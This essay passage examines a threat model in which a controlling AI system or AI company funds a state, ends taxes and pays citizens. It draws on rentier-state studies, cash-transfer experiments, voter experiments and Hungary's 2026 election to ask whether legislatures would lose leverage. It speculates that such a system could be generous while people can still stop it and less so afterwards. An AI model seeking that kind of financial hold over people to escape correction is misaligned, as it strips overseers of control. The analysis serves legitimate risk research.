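In 1628 the English Parliament made Charles I accept the Petition of Right, under which nobody should have to pay a tax without Parliament's consent. He dissolved Parliament in March 1629 and did not call another for eleven years.

Charles I lived on whatever he could collect without a vote in Parliament. He took customs duties that Parliament had never properly granted him, and these grew as trade recovered. He fined landowners who had failed to come forward for a knighthood at his coronation. From 1634 he demanded ship money, a traditional levy on ports for the navy, and a year later he extended it to inland counties. In its best years the levy brought in nearly £200,000, almost all of what he asked for. He also made peace with France and Spain because he couldn't afford to fight them.

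John Hampden, a wealthy landowner, refused to pay his ship money. In 1638 the judges decided for the king by seven to five, largely on the ground that only he could judge when the kingdom was in danger. The Petition of Right was still in force, but nobody could use it to restrain him.

War with Scotland ended this arrangement. Charles tried to impose a new prayer book there in 1637, the Scots raised an army, and fighting it cost more than he had. He called a Parliament in April 1640 and dissolved it after three weeks because it refused to vote him money until he dealt with its grievances. By August the Scots had occupied Newcastle, and the truce that followed required him to pay them £850 a day. English taxpayers could see how weak he was, and sheriffs collected only about a fifth of the latest ship money. The Parliament that met in November soon made him agree that Parliaments would meet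 at least every three years, that he could not dissolve this one without its consent, and that ship money was illegal.

Charles's independent revenue was only just enough for peacetime, so Parliament regained its leverage when he faced a large expense. A controlling system whose income exceeded the cost of any likely emergency would never have to recall Parliament. It would also not need the unpaid sheriffs and constables who stopped collecting for Charles in 1640. However, Charles's subjects hated his levies, so we cannot infer anything from his reign about a ruler who abolishes taxes and is loved for it.

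### Rentier states and the argument over oil

The economist Hossein Mahdavy described rentier states in a 1970 study mainly about Iran. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in *The Rentier State* (1987). In Beblawi's account, only a few people produce such a state's income, the government receives it, and everyone else is involved only in spending it. Luciani distinguished states that hand out money from states that have to collect it. A government that mostly hands out money can govern without its people's consent, and the people have less reason to ask how it spends money they never paid in.

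AI income would differ from oil income in who pays it. Foreigners pay for most exported oil, while an AI company that sells to the country's own residents gets its money from them through prices. Residents could in principle stop buying, which gives them some leverage if they can manage without the service.

In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross tested the theory with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He scored democracy from 0 to 10 and controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies) and each country's score five years earlier. He estimated that relying on oil exports as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 lowered a state's score by about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but food exports did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and brings the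 state little unearned income.

Ross also tested whether a lack of taxes explained oil's effect on democracy. States that raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, and controlling for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 percent. A lack of taxes may therefore explain part of oil's effect, but probably not most of it. The link between taxes and democracy also faded when he measured them two or three years apart. This is a problem for premise 4, which depends on the end of taxation having a lasting effect.

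Oil states may also have been undemocratic for reasons that have nothing to do with oil. To account for this, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as their oil income grew. They judged that 45 of 53 countries that relied on natural resources had benefited or shown no effect. Most of Ross's results, including the one for oil, had also lost statistical significance when he compared countries only with themselves.

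Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it, or five times as often if only countries with at least $500 of oil per person count as producers. Andersen and Ross objected that Haber and Menaldo had examined whether oil states became more democratic without asking how much faster other states had.

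Ross was defending a theory he had helped to establish, so work by others deserves extra weight. In 2017, Lall used statistical methods to correct for missing data and sided with Andersen and Ross. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent used several time-series methods in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* and found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on three measures of democracy and civil freedom.

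If oil money protects autocrats, losing it should weaken them. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries whose oil production had peaked. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them had become more democratic. After fifteen years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to other countries, and by about 20 points among the larger producers.

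On balance I would expect oil money to help governments resist democracy once they control it themselves, at least since about 1980.

Most of this evidence concerns dictatorships that stayed dictatorships, but the AI scenario starts in a democracy. Morrison, in *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability*, looked at all government income other than taxes, including foreign aid, and found that it was associated with greater stability in both democracies and dictatorships. It was also associated with lower taxes on the elite in democracies and more social spending in dictatorships. If AI income works the same way, it might protect whatever system of government is in place when it arrives.

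### Two explanations of Norway

Norway has a great deal of oil and is one of the most democratic countries in the world. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, credits Norway's institutions. It cites the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who pointed out that Norway already had a stable democracy, an honest civil service, working courts and a critical press when it found oil. It also cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

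Another explanation is that Norway never depended on oil as much as the Gulf monarchies do. *The Intelligence Curse* reports that oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's state revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. Norwegians still pay income tax and a 25 percent sales tax on most goods, so their government needs them to work, spend and file honest returns.

If strong institutions protected Norway's democracy, an established democracy could probably live entirely on AI income and remain a democracy, but if the remaining taxes protected it, abolishing them would put that democracy in danger. Norway's case can't show which explanation is right, because the country has both strong institutions and high taxes. It was also already fairly rich before its oil income. In Ross's 2001 estimates, a new oil field yielding $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million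 people by nearly a full point if income per person was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

Botswana gives some support to the institutional explanation. It held its first national election in 1965, before it had any diamond mines, and by the late 1980s minerals supplied about half of government revenue. It kept holding competitive elections, and in 2024 the party that had governed since independence lost and left office. But because Botswana still needed other revenue, it is limited evidence about a state that doesn't need to tax its people at all.

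### Experiments on paying tax

Countries differ in too many ways for these comparisons to show what paying tax does to a citizen. Jonathan Weigel (2020) studied this in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where the provincial government sent property tax collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods among 356. Most residents had never received a formal tax demand. In the neighbourhoods with collectors, 11.6 percent of owners paid, compared with 0.1 percent in the others.

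Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were also about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government, an increase of 31 percent. Taking part cost the average person roughly a day's household income in time and travel. Far more people received a tax demand than paid, so being asked to pay may have mattered as much as paying. Weigel also found that residents came to see the government as more capable, which could make engaging with it seem more worthwhile. An AI system in control could give the same impression by running good hospitals, without taxing anyone.

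Laura Paler (2013) ran an experiment with 1,863 people in Blora, an Indonesian district. Some of them did an exercise that made them think of the district's budget as their own taxes, and others learned about its income from windfalls such as natural resources. The tax group was more willing to monitor the budget and to take political action against the incumbent. The difference narrowed when people also learned how the district spent its money. Publishing detailed accounts might therefore keep a public that pays no taxes interested in where the money goes.

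However, Brandon de la Cuesta and colleagues (2019) found that people in Ghana and Uganda demanded about as much accountability for oil and aid money as for taxes. All these studies took place in countries where few people pay direct taxes. Voters who have paid income tax for decades might keep demanding accountability long after it ended, though their children might not.

Premise 4 depends both on what people demand and on whether the government has a reason to listen. In Kananga, the government had a reason because it hoped to collect the tax again.

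### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine apply the theory of the rentier state to advanced AI. In their account, states and companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in money through taxes or profits, and because they can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. A state that wants more tax builds schools, roads and fair courts, because these make its citizens more productive. If AI does the work, the schools no longer pay for themselves. They expect AI to weaken the incentive to invest in people more than oil does, because AI keeps improving, does not run out and can replace the officials and soldiers whom an oil state still needs.

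They don't expect taxes to disappear, but they would watch for corporate taxes to make up a growing share of state revenue, until the accounts look like those of an oil or mining state. In 2022 that share was 11.5 percent in the average OECD state.

A government that doesn't need taxes is usually expected to neglect its public, but the controlling system in this threat model is generous. Oil states have done both. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had slightly more than $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists who compared the two countries, argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible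 threat of revolt. Oman's sultan was fighting a rebellion when he came to power.

This suggests that generosity can be a response to leverage. A controlling system might pay people well while they could still stop it, and less once they couldn't. Drago and Laine make a similar point about autocrats, who can return to repression once the threat has passed.

*Gradual Disempowerment* also compares an AI-funded state with a rentier state, but focuses more on how democratic institutions could continue after losing their effect. Elections would still be held, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Because citizens contributed little revenue, the state would lose less by ignoring them or taking away their liberties. Nobody would have to plan this, because each department would adopt AI to work faster and at lower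 cost.

Forethought researcher Tom Davidson agrees that states would lose their incentive to serve citizens whose work has no economic value. But in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes, he says he thinks power would end up with a small number of capital owners, executives and officials. He cannot see how competition would disempower these people too, as long as their AI systems were honest and did what they wanted. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

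This disagreement matters less for premise 4 than it seems to, because a legislature could lose the power of the purse to a few executives as easily as to a machine. Two of Davidson's other objections matter more. He argues that humans could tax AI earnings at more than 50 percent and share out the proceeds, and that a slow process gives people time to see what is happening and respond. Both objections are reasonable while the state can still make the companies pay, but they are much weaker once it may have lost the power to collect such a tax from an unwilling company. People would therefore have to respond while they were still enjoying the tax cuts.

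### How much American revenue depends on work

The United States government is still far from being funded by AI. Price and Suresh (2026) calculate in the RAND study *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* that 84 percent of federal revenue in 2024 came from individual and payroll taxes. Global Government Forum's *AI’s displacement of workers necessitates ‘ambitious fiscal innovation’, says US think tank* gives a lower figure for labour, about three quarters. Individual income tax also falls on dividends and capital gains, so the 84 percent probably includes some tax on income from capital.

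Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show that this revenue falls as a share of output as machines replace workers. If capital earns a share α of output and the state taxes wages at a rate τ, the tax raises τ(1 − α) of output. In the United States today, workers earn roughly 60 percent of output, so a 30 percent tax on wages would raise about 18 percent of output. If the workers' share fell to 5 percent, the same rate would raise 1.5 percent of output, and no rate could raise more than 5 percent.

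A state could tax other things instead. Korinek and Lockwood recommend moving first to taxes on consumption, and then taxing AI capital directly if AI systems come to use most resources for their own purposes. In their simplest model, the tax on AI capital would be about 4 percent a year. Under a consumption tax, people would still be taxpayers, but many would pay with money the state or a company had given them. They might still feel like taxpayers, as the residents of Kananga did, and ask more questions, but they would have little leverage, because a government loses nothing when people refuse to return part of the money it gave them.

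Replacing the lost revenue would be hard even if Congress wanted to do it. Price and Suresh estimate that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double before profits were taxed as heavily as wages are now. That assumes a few companies own the AI and make large profits. If many firms sold AI at cost, prices and profits would fall, and so would tax receipts. Cheap AI would therefore be worse for the treasury, but it would make it less likely that a company could fund the state in place of taxes, since none would earn enough.

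Other forecasts are more optimistic because they assume milder changes. *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn, 2026) projects that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion to federal revenue by 2030. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) explains that the gain would be smaller than in earlier booms because more of the new income would go to capital. The top federal tax rate is 37 percent on wages, but 21 percent on corporate profits and 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains.

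Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, look thirty years ahead. In their most disruptive scenario, productivity grows one percentage point a year faster than officially projected, unemployment rises by two points, and another 4 percent of adults leave the labour force.

All the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. Federal debt still ends up lower than it otherwise would, by 49 percent of GDP. If well-paid workers in that fifth shared the gains, the reduction would be 94 percent of GDP, because the government taxes their wages more heavily than income from capital.

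The RAND study and this one differ mainly in how much work disappears. Price and Suresh include a case in which AI replaces all human labour, while most people keep their jobs in Dynan and colleagues' scenarios. Much of the improvement in debt also comes from spending growing more slowly than the economy, which voters may not accept. ITIF, a think tank that generally favours new technology, argues that AI will not destroy the tax base and that shifting taxes onto capital could slow innovation.

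In all of these forecasts, the country still has taxes and Congress still sets the rates, but they suggest when premise 2 might become tempting. Price and Suresh compare the budget shock from displaced workers to that of a recession, even if those workers find similar jobs. A company that offered to cover the deficit in such a year might find more support than it would today.

### Voters who pay no tax

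The simplest reply to premise 4 is that people can vote whether or not they pay tax. Many American households owe no federal income tax in a given year, and politicians still compete for their support.

The Pacific island state of Nauru shows that a democracy can survive without taxing incomes. After independence in 1968 it relied largely on phosphate mining and had no income tax until 2014. Nauruans elected their parliament freely throughout that time, and it often voted governments out.

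Voters were less successful at protecting the money. Successive governments lost most of Nauru's trust fund on bad investments, including a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci. The country also has only about 10,000 people, so ministers and voters tend to know one another.

Kuwait has no personal income tax. From 1963 its citizens elected an assembly that questioned ministers aggressively and drove some from office, but the emir suspended it in 1976 and again in 1986. After Iraq invaded in 1990, the ruling family needed support from Kuwaitis and foreign allies, so it promised to restore the assembly, which voters elected in 1992. As with Charles I, an emergency did more than the constitution to bring the assembly back. In May 2024 a later emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years, and the assembly could not respond by cutting off his money.

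In Nauru, the elected parliament chose the government that held the money, while in Kuwait a hereditary ruler held it. This difference probably matters more than whether voters pay tax. AI income could reach a country in several ways that would leave its legislature with very different powers.

| How the AI income arrives | Who decides how to spend it | What the legislature can still withhold |
| --- | --- | --- |
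| The state taxes many AI companies | The legislature | All public spending; no single company can bankrupt the state |
| The state taxes one dominant company | The legislature, while the company pays | Public spending, at the risk of losing the main taxpayer |
| The state owns the AI, and its income goes into the budget | The legislature | The budget of any ministry that disobeys |
| The company funds public services itself | The company | Very little money |
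| The company also pays citizens directly | The company | Very little money, and voters may blame the legislature if payments stop |

An executive with its own income can bypass a legislature that has full legal control of the budget. In the 1980s the US Congress barred the government from funding the Contras, rebels in Nicaragua. Officials in the Reagan administration secretly sold weapons to Iran and passed at least $3.8 million of the profit to the Contras. Congress found out and held public hearings, and several officials faced prosecution. Congress could respond this way because the administration needed it for nearly everything else.

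The reply about voting therefore succeeds against a broad version of premise 4, in which democracy fails as soon as citizens stop paying taxes, but not against a narrower version, in which the controlling system receives the income itself and decides how to spend it. Voters could then still elect any parliament they liked, and it could pass laws, but it could not withhold money. A country could partly avoid this by putting AI income through the public budget and cutting its income tax to a very low rate instead of abolishing it. People would still file returns, the tax office would keep its staff, and parliament could raise the rate again if the company stopped paying.

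## Whether benefits buy political support

A parliament that cannot cut off the controlling system's money might still prevail if voters support the parliament. Premise 3 implies that they won't, because they will be grateful for the benefits or afraid of losing them. People can fear losing a benefit without being grateful for it, like the diabetic who detests the company. Benefits could also protect a ruler if voters disapprove of an abuse of power but still vote for the ruler because they care more about the benefits.

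### Gratitude to whoever pays

The best evidence that payments win support comes from Uruguay. A left-wing coalition took office there in March 2005, after a severe economic crisis, and soon began paying about $70 a month to some 100,000 poor households, nearly a tenth of all households in the country. The payment was more than half the income the average applicant family had reported. Officials used a formula to estimate each applicant's income from details such as housing and schooling, and only households below a cut-off qualified. Researchers wrote the formula months after applicants had given these details, so nobody could have tailored their answers to it. Families just above and just below the cut-off therefore differed little except in whether they received the money.

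*Government transfers and political support* (Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito, 2011) compared these families. Interviewers asked them whether the current government was better than the previous one, worse or the same. If "better" counts as 1 and "the same" as a half, support averaged 91 percent among families who just qualified and 77 percent among those who just missed out. The payment raised support by 11 to 13 percentage points, depending on the statistical method. Most of the change came from people who would otherwise have rated the two governments equally.

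Three months after the cash payments ended, a gap in support of 8 to 12 points remained. This suggests lasting gratitude, although many former recipients still had a food card that their neighbours had not yet received. Manacorda and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't rely on gratitude, in which voters know little about politicians and treat a payment as a sign of whom the government cares about. These voters support the government because they expect it to favour them again, and they could change their minds if it gave them reason to expect less.

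Because the programme reached only a tenth of households, a 12-point rise in support among them would have added little more than one point to the government's national support. If a payment to everyone had the same effect, it would add 12 points, which would decide most elections but leave a large opposition. None of the studies discussed here can test whether a universal payment would have that effect. They all compare people who received a benefit, or received it early, with people who did not, and a universal payment would leave no such comparison group.

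In Mexico, a study of real election results also found a gain for the government, but the gain disappeared when other researchers checked the data. From 1997, a programme called Progresa paid poor rural families about $35 a month if their children attended school and the family went to medical check-ups. As an experiment, some villages, chosen at random, joined early and others joined about two years later. *Do Conditional Cash Transfers Affect Electoral Behavior?* (De La O, 2013) compared the two groups in the presidential election of July 2000, which the ruling party lost after about seventy years in power. In the early villages, turnout was 7 percent higher and the ruling party's vote share was 9 percent higher, while support for the opposition was the same. De La O concluded that the programme had brought out the party's existing supporters without converting anyone.

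Imai, King and Velasco Rivera (2020), in *Do Nonpartisan Programmatic Policies Have Partisan Electoral Effects?*, found serious errors in these data. De La O had matched villages to voting precincts by name, but the census and electoral offices often used different names for one village or the same name for two. The data placed Ciudad Valles, which has more than 100,000 inhabitants, in a precinct that actually contained six hamlets with a total of 97. When Imai and colleagues located the villages by map coordinates instead, they found no statistically significant effect on turnout or on the ruling party's vote.

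Imai and colleagues also had their own experiment on Seguro Popular, a Mexican health insurance scheme. *Public Policy for the Poor?* (King, Gakidou and colleagues, 2009) reports the experiment, which grouped health districts into 74 matched pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to get the scheme first. In the 2006 presidential election that followed, the governing party did no better in the districts with insurance. In the simplest regression that Imai and colleagues report, its vote share was 0.9 points lower, with a standard error of 2.2, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 3. This rules out a ten-point swing across a district, but not a small electoral reward.

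Uganda's government made a much larger gift and seems to have lost votes as a result. In 2008 it invited groups of young people in the country's poor north to apply for money to start trades such as carpentry and tailoring. Of 535 eligible groups, 265 won grants in a lottery, worth about a year's income for each member. Four years later, the winners were earning 38 percent more than the losers. Blattman, Emeriau and Fiala (2018), in *Do anti-poverty programs sway voters?*, found that the winners were no more likely to support the ruling party and slightly more likely to campaign and vote for the opposition. In the 2011 election, 88 percent of the losing applicants said they had voted for the president, and the figure was 4 points lower among the winners. About 7 percent of the winners had joined an opposition party or worked for one, compared with about 4 percent of the losers.

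These differences are small and self-reported, and Blattman and colleagues had not planned to study politics when they designed the experiment. By the 2016 election, the two groups supported the president at almost the same rate. Recipients may have credited the foreign donors who helped finance the programme, or become more political by meeting regularly in groups. Blattman and colleagues think it more likely that people with a decent income no longer needed the small sums and favours that the ruling party handed out at elections.

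If this explanation is right, the form of a benefit matters as much as its size. The Ugandans turned a single grant into a livelihood that the government could not easily take back. A controlling AI system would win more loyalty by paying people every month than by setting them up in business. In an economy where AI does most of the work, the second option might not be possible anyway.

Other differences help explain why the studies disagree. Uruguay's new government had created its programme and advertised it heavily, so voters knew whom to credit. Imai and colleagues studied policies whose fixed rules left the governing party no discretion, and they doubt that voters would reward a party for something it could not give or withhold. Zucco's *When Payouts Pay Off* (2013) complicates this explanation. It finds that cash transfers in Brazil were associated with more votes for the governing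 party's candidate in three presidential elections, although the party in power changed during that time. The size of the transfers probably matters too. *Electoral reciprocity in programmatic redistribution* (Galiani, Hajj and colleagues, 2016) finds that small transfers in Honduras had no effect on the 2001 election, while larger ones before the 2013 election helped the governing party. The Uruguayan result also comes from a survey, and people may express more support for a government to an interviewer than they show when they vote.

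The payments in the AI scenario resemble Uruguay's more than Mexico's because they are large, regular and paid in the company's name. On this evidence, they would probably win the company some goodwill, but nowhere near unanimous support.

### Fear of losing a benefit

Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan came to power intending to shrink the welfare state, but the political scientist Paul Pierson found in *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) that most of it survived them. An established benefit creates groups that defend it. People plan their retirement around a pension, and organisations form to represent pensioners. A cut would cost each person who relies on the pension a lot and save each taxpayer very little, so the losers notice it and vote accordingly while the winners hardly think about it. Political scientists call this policy feedback, meaning that a policy changes the politics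 that follow it. In May 1981, for example, Reagan's administration proposed cutting pensions for Americans who retired early, and within days the Senate voted 96 to 0 against the idea.

Thatcher managed to cut an earnings-related state pension while few people were drawing much from it, as it had existed only since 1978. A benefit therefore takes time to gain defenders. A legislature would find it easier to limit a controlling system in the first years of the payments than a generation later.

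Losing a benefit also seems to affect votes more than gaining one. Baumgartner's *The Electoral Effects of Conditional Cash Transfers* reports that in Brazil, expanding benefits raised turnout but brought governments little lasting reward, while voters appear to have punished governments when people lost benefits.

The groups Pierson describes defend the benefit but feel no duty to whoever introduced it. Britain's Labour government created the National Health Service in 1948 and lost power in 1951. The Conservatives, who had voted against the bill, kept the service because it was popular. British voters could change the government without losing their doctors because the same treasury would pay the doctors under either party.

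A company that pays people from its own earnings is in a stronger position than Labour was. Unless there is a fallback, people who want to keep the payments have to keep the company too, whatever they think of it. Policy feedback would then protect the controlling system itself.

Politicians sometimes deliberately exploit voters' fear of losing benefits. Isabela Mares and Lauren Young's *Conditionality and Coercion* (2019) describes mayors in rural Hungary who pressured poor voters by controlling their access to public-works jobs. A secret ballot gives some protection, because the mayor cannot be sure how anyone voted. Mexico's government went further and printed a notice on Progresa's materials that no candidate could grant or withhold the money.

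Neither safeguard would help much against a controlling AI system. A mayor has to threaten people one at a time and find out who disobeyed. But if switching off the system would stop payments across the whole country, everyone who votes to do so is voting to lose their own income, even if nobody knows how they voted.

### Overlooking abuses of power

In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) tested how much voters will give up to defend democracy. They asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to choose between invented candidates with randomly assigned parties and policies. Some candidates also held an undemocratic position, for instance that a governor should ignore court rulings by judges from the other party.

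Taking an undemocratic position cost a candidate 11.7 percent of his votes on average, but only 3.5 percent in match-ups that resembled real elections. About 13 percent of respondents were willing to punish the candidate when that meant voting against their own party. Most respondents could tell democratic practices from undemocratic ones, so ignorance does not explain these results. They punished candidates more severely for having an affair or underpaying their taxes than for taking undemocratic positions.

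Graham and Svolik explain these choices with a simple model. A voter's ideal policy is a point *x* on a scale, and a candidate's platform is another point *y*. The voter's satisfaction with the candidate is

−α(*x* − *y*)² − δ*M*,

where α is how much the voter cares about policy and δ is how much the voter cares about democracy. *M* is 1 if the candidate is undemocratic and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10, α is 1 and δ is 12. Candidate A stands at 8 and candidate B at 2. If both are democratic, everyone above 5 votes for A. If A is undemocratic, the dividing line moves to 6. Voters between 5 and 6 prefer A's policies but vote for B for the sake of democracy, while everyone above 6 still votes for A. If A were undemocratic but stood at 6, with B at 4, the line would move to 8. Voters punish an undemocratic candidate more readily when a rival offers similar policies.

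The model has no place for a payment to every citizen, but it is easy to add one. If A's victory brings each voter a benefit worth *b*, the dividing line moves by

(δ − *b*) / 2α(*y*A − *y*B).

In the first example, a benefit worth 6 halves the movement, and a benefit worth 12 removes it, so A faces no penalty for his undemocratic position. But if B can credibly promise the same payment, *b* cancels out and A faces the full penalty again. A generous ruler is therefore much safer when no rival could continue the payments.

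Few experiments have tested whether money buys political support, and most of the evidence concerns other policies. *Identity, Partisanship, Polarization*, a study for Germany's Friedrich Ebert Foundation, finds that voters more readily overlook violations of democratic norms when a candidate offers the policies they want on identity issues. In Graham and Svolik's experiment, even centrist voters would accept a democratic candidate over an undemocratic one only if the democratic candidate's policies were at most 10 to 15 percent further from their own.

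Later studies confirm that voters punish undemocratic candidates, though unevenly. Scoggins (2022), in *When Are Democracies at Risk of Democratic Decline?*, combined many such experiments and found a reliable penalty on average, but warned that the average hides an important subset of contests. *Young People Punish Undemocratic Behaviour Less Than Older People* (Frederiksen 2023) based the finding in its title on five studies in ten countries. If the age gap reflects when people were born and not just their age, the penalty will shrink as older voters die.

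How people define democracy also affects how they vote. PsyPost's *Why do voters support candidates who undermine democracy?* describes a study in which voters with a liberal idea of democracy were much more likely to reject candidates who broke democratic norms. Voters who thought that whatever a majority backs is democratic, even if it weakens independent institutions, punished violations less. If a parliament had voted to give the controlling system its powers, these voters might see no violation.

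Surveys may also exaggerate the penalty, because respondents give up nothing by rejecting an imaginary candidate. The political scientist Trevor Incerti found such a gap in research on corruption, where voters punished corrupt candidates by about 32 percentage points in survey experiments and by zero in field experiments. Graham and Svolik also looked at a real election, the 2017 vote for Montana's seat in the House of Representatives. The Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a journalist the day before the election. Many people had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik could compare their votes with those cast on election day. Only politically moderate precincts turned against Gianforte, and he won.

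### Hungary in April 2026

Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary offered large, visible benefits and spent years weakening the checks on its power. From 2013 it cut household energy prices and held them well below market levels. It made suppliers print the saving on every bill in orange, the colour of Orbán's party, Fidesz. In 2020 it exempted mothers of four or more children from income tax. It extended the exemption to mothers of three in October 2025 and to younger mothers of two in January 2026, three months before an election.

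Orbán had other advantages. According to To Vima's *Ουγγαρία* (2026), a Greek news report on the result, he controlled the public media, and most private outlets supported him. Under his electoral law, the opposition party Tisza needed about 5 percent more votes than Fidesz to win a bare majority of seats.

Orbán lost heavily in the election on April 12, 2026. Tisza, led by Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider, won 53 percent of the party-list vote. Fidesz won 39 percent, down from 54 percent four years earlier. Turnout was 79 percent, the highest since the end of communism. Xinhua's *Hungary's Tisza party wins parliamentary elections, defeating Orban's ruling coalition* (2026) reported that Orbán conceded that evening and called the result "painful but unambiguous". Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats, enough to change the constitution.

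This is strong evidence that generous benefits do not make a government safe from its voters. Mothers who had just stopped paying income tax could still vote against the man who had exempted them, and given such a lopsided result, many probably did.

Hungary's 2026 election is weaker evidence that voters will punish abuses of power. Hungarians had re-elected Orbán three times after he rewrote the constitution and put loyalists in charge of supposedly independent bodies. By 2026 they had also been through inflation of more than 25 percent and several years of very little growth. Tisza campaigned against corruption and for the rule of law, according to Xinhua, but *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a review of the election by the pro-democracy group D-Hub, stresses that Magyar kept to bread-and-butter issues. Nobody can say how many people would have voted against Orbán if they had been getting richer,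 as they would be in the AI scenario.

Voters had little reason to fear losing their benefits, because Magyar promised to keep the energy price caps and the mothers' tax exemptions, so *b* cancelled out in the model above. He could also offer to recover money that the European Union had frozen over concerns about the rule of law in Hungary, which Orbán could not. D-Hub's review puts the amount that the new government set out to recover at €16.4 billion. The challenger had to promise to keep the benefits, which supports Pierson's view that established benefits are hard to remove, whoever is in power.

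Hungary is therefore a fairly close parallel to a state that runs on AI, where a new government would inherit the machines along with the treasury and could promise to continue the benefits. Someone challenging a private company that funded the country from its own profits could promise this only if the company agreed to keep paying or someone else could pay.

The opposition also solved the coordination problem that Weingast described. Magyar visited more than 700 towns and villages, and about 2,500 local groups campaigned for Tisza, including in rural areas where Fidesz had seemed unbeatable. People who had thought they were alone in opposing the government could see that neighbours opposed it too. Much of the campaigning happened in person, where Orbán's control of the media was of limited use.

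### Public opinion on AI in 2026

Hundreds of millions of people use AI, many without paying, but there is little sign that this has made them political supporters of the companies that supply it. *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, reports a May 2026 King's College London poll in which only 7 percent of the British public thought the economic benefits of AI would be shared fairly, while 65 percent expected them to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies.

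In the United States, opposition to data centres grew during 2026 and crossed party lines. Byrne notes that both Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, and Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, called for a halt to new ones. Byrne also quotes the think tank Third Way, which concluded that this opposition has less to do with AI than with distrust of large corporations and government. Pierson's reasoning about cuts also applies here. A data centre's neighbours have to live with the building and its demand for power, while its benefits are spread thinly among users everywhere, few of whom will defend it at a planning meeting.

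Users sometimes defend a service they like. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people complained that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. These users were defending the model against the company that made it, as pensioners defend a pension against the government that pays it.

It is hard to judge from this how people would respond to the benefits in premise 2, because no AI company has yet abolished anyone's taxes or paid a whole country an income. Byrne wants Britain to set up a National AI Dividend Fund, a permanent public fund that would take a share of the profits that public money, land or data help to create. He hopes this would make voters more willing to accept AI. If it did, some of the credit would probably go to the state rather than the companies.

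## Gifts, legal entitlements and ownership

A monthly payment from a public fund like the one Byrne proposes would be worth as much to the recipient as an equal payment from an AI company, but different people could stop it. The giver of a gift can end it at will. A law requires someone to pay a legal entitlement, so a court will order payment until a legislature changes the law. An ownership share makes the recipient a part-owner of the business, with the right to vote on who runs it and to sell the share.

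### $1,000 a month in three forms

Suppose an AI company gives every adult in a country $1,000 a month. Its directors could stop the payments to everyone, or only to towns that had held protests, and could do it the week before parliament voted on a law they disliked. A promise to pay for life would do little to prevent this, because English and American courts don't usually enforce a promise to give someone money for nothing in return. From 2020 to 2023 the research group OpenResearch paid 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month, partly with money from Sam Altman. The payments then ended, as the researchers had said they would, and the recipients had no right to more.

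Now suppose that parliament taxes the company and pays the $1,000 itself, under a statute that entitles every adult to it. The directors can no longer single out a town, but parliament can end the payments by repealing the statute. Two US Supreme Court rulings suggest that such a right protects people from officials who ignore the rules, but much less from the legislature that writes them. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Court held that New York could not cut off a family's welfare payments without first giving them a hearing. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), it let Congress take away the pension of Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant who had worked for 19 years in jobs that counted towards it. The government had deported him for belonging to the Communist Party in the 1930s.

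Parliament could also order the company to pay people directly. Anyone whose payments stopped could then sue and would win. But if nobody could restrain the company, the entitlement would be worth no more than a gift.

Shares that pay $12,000 a year are worth about $240,000 if they pay out 5 percent of their value annually. Their owner could sell them, invest the money elsewhere and no longer depend on the company's goodwill. But shareholders have no general right to a dividend. Directors decide whether to pay one, and shareholders who object need enough votes to replace them. Voting power is not always proportional to dividends. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta with well under a fifth of its stock, because many of his shares carry ten votes each. A public that owned a twentieth of Meta's ordinary shares could collect dividends but could not outvote him.

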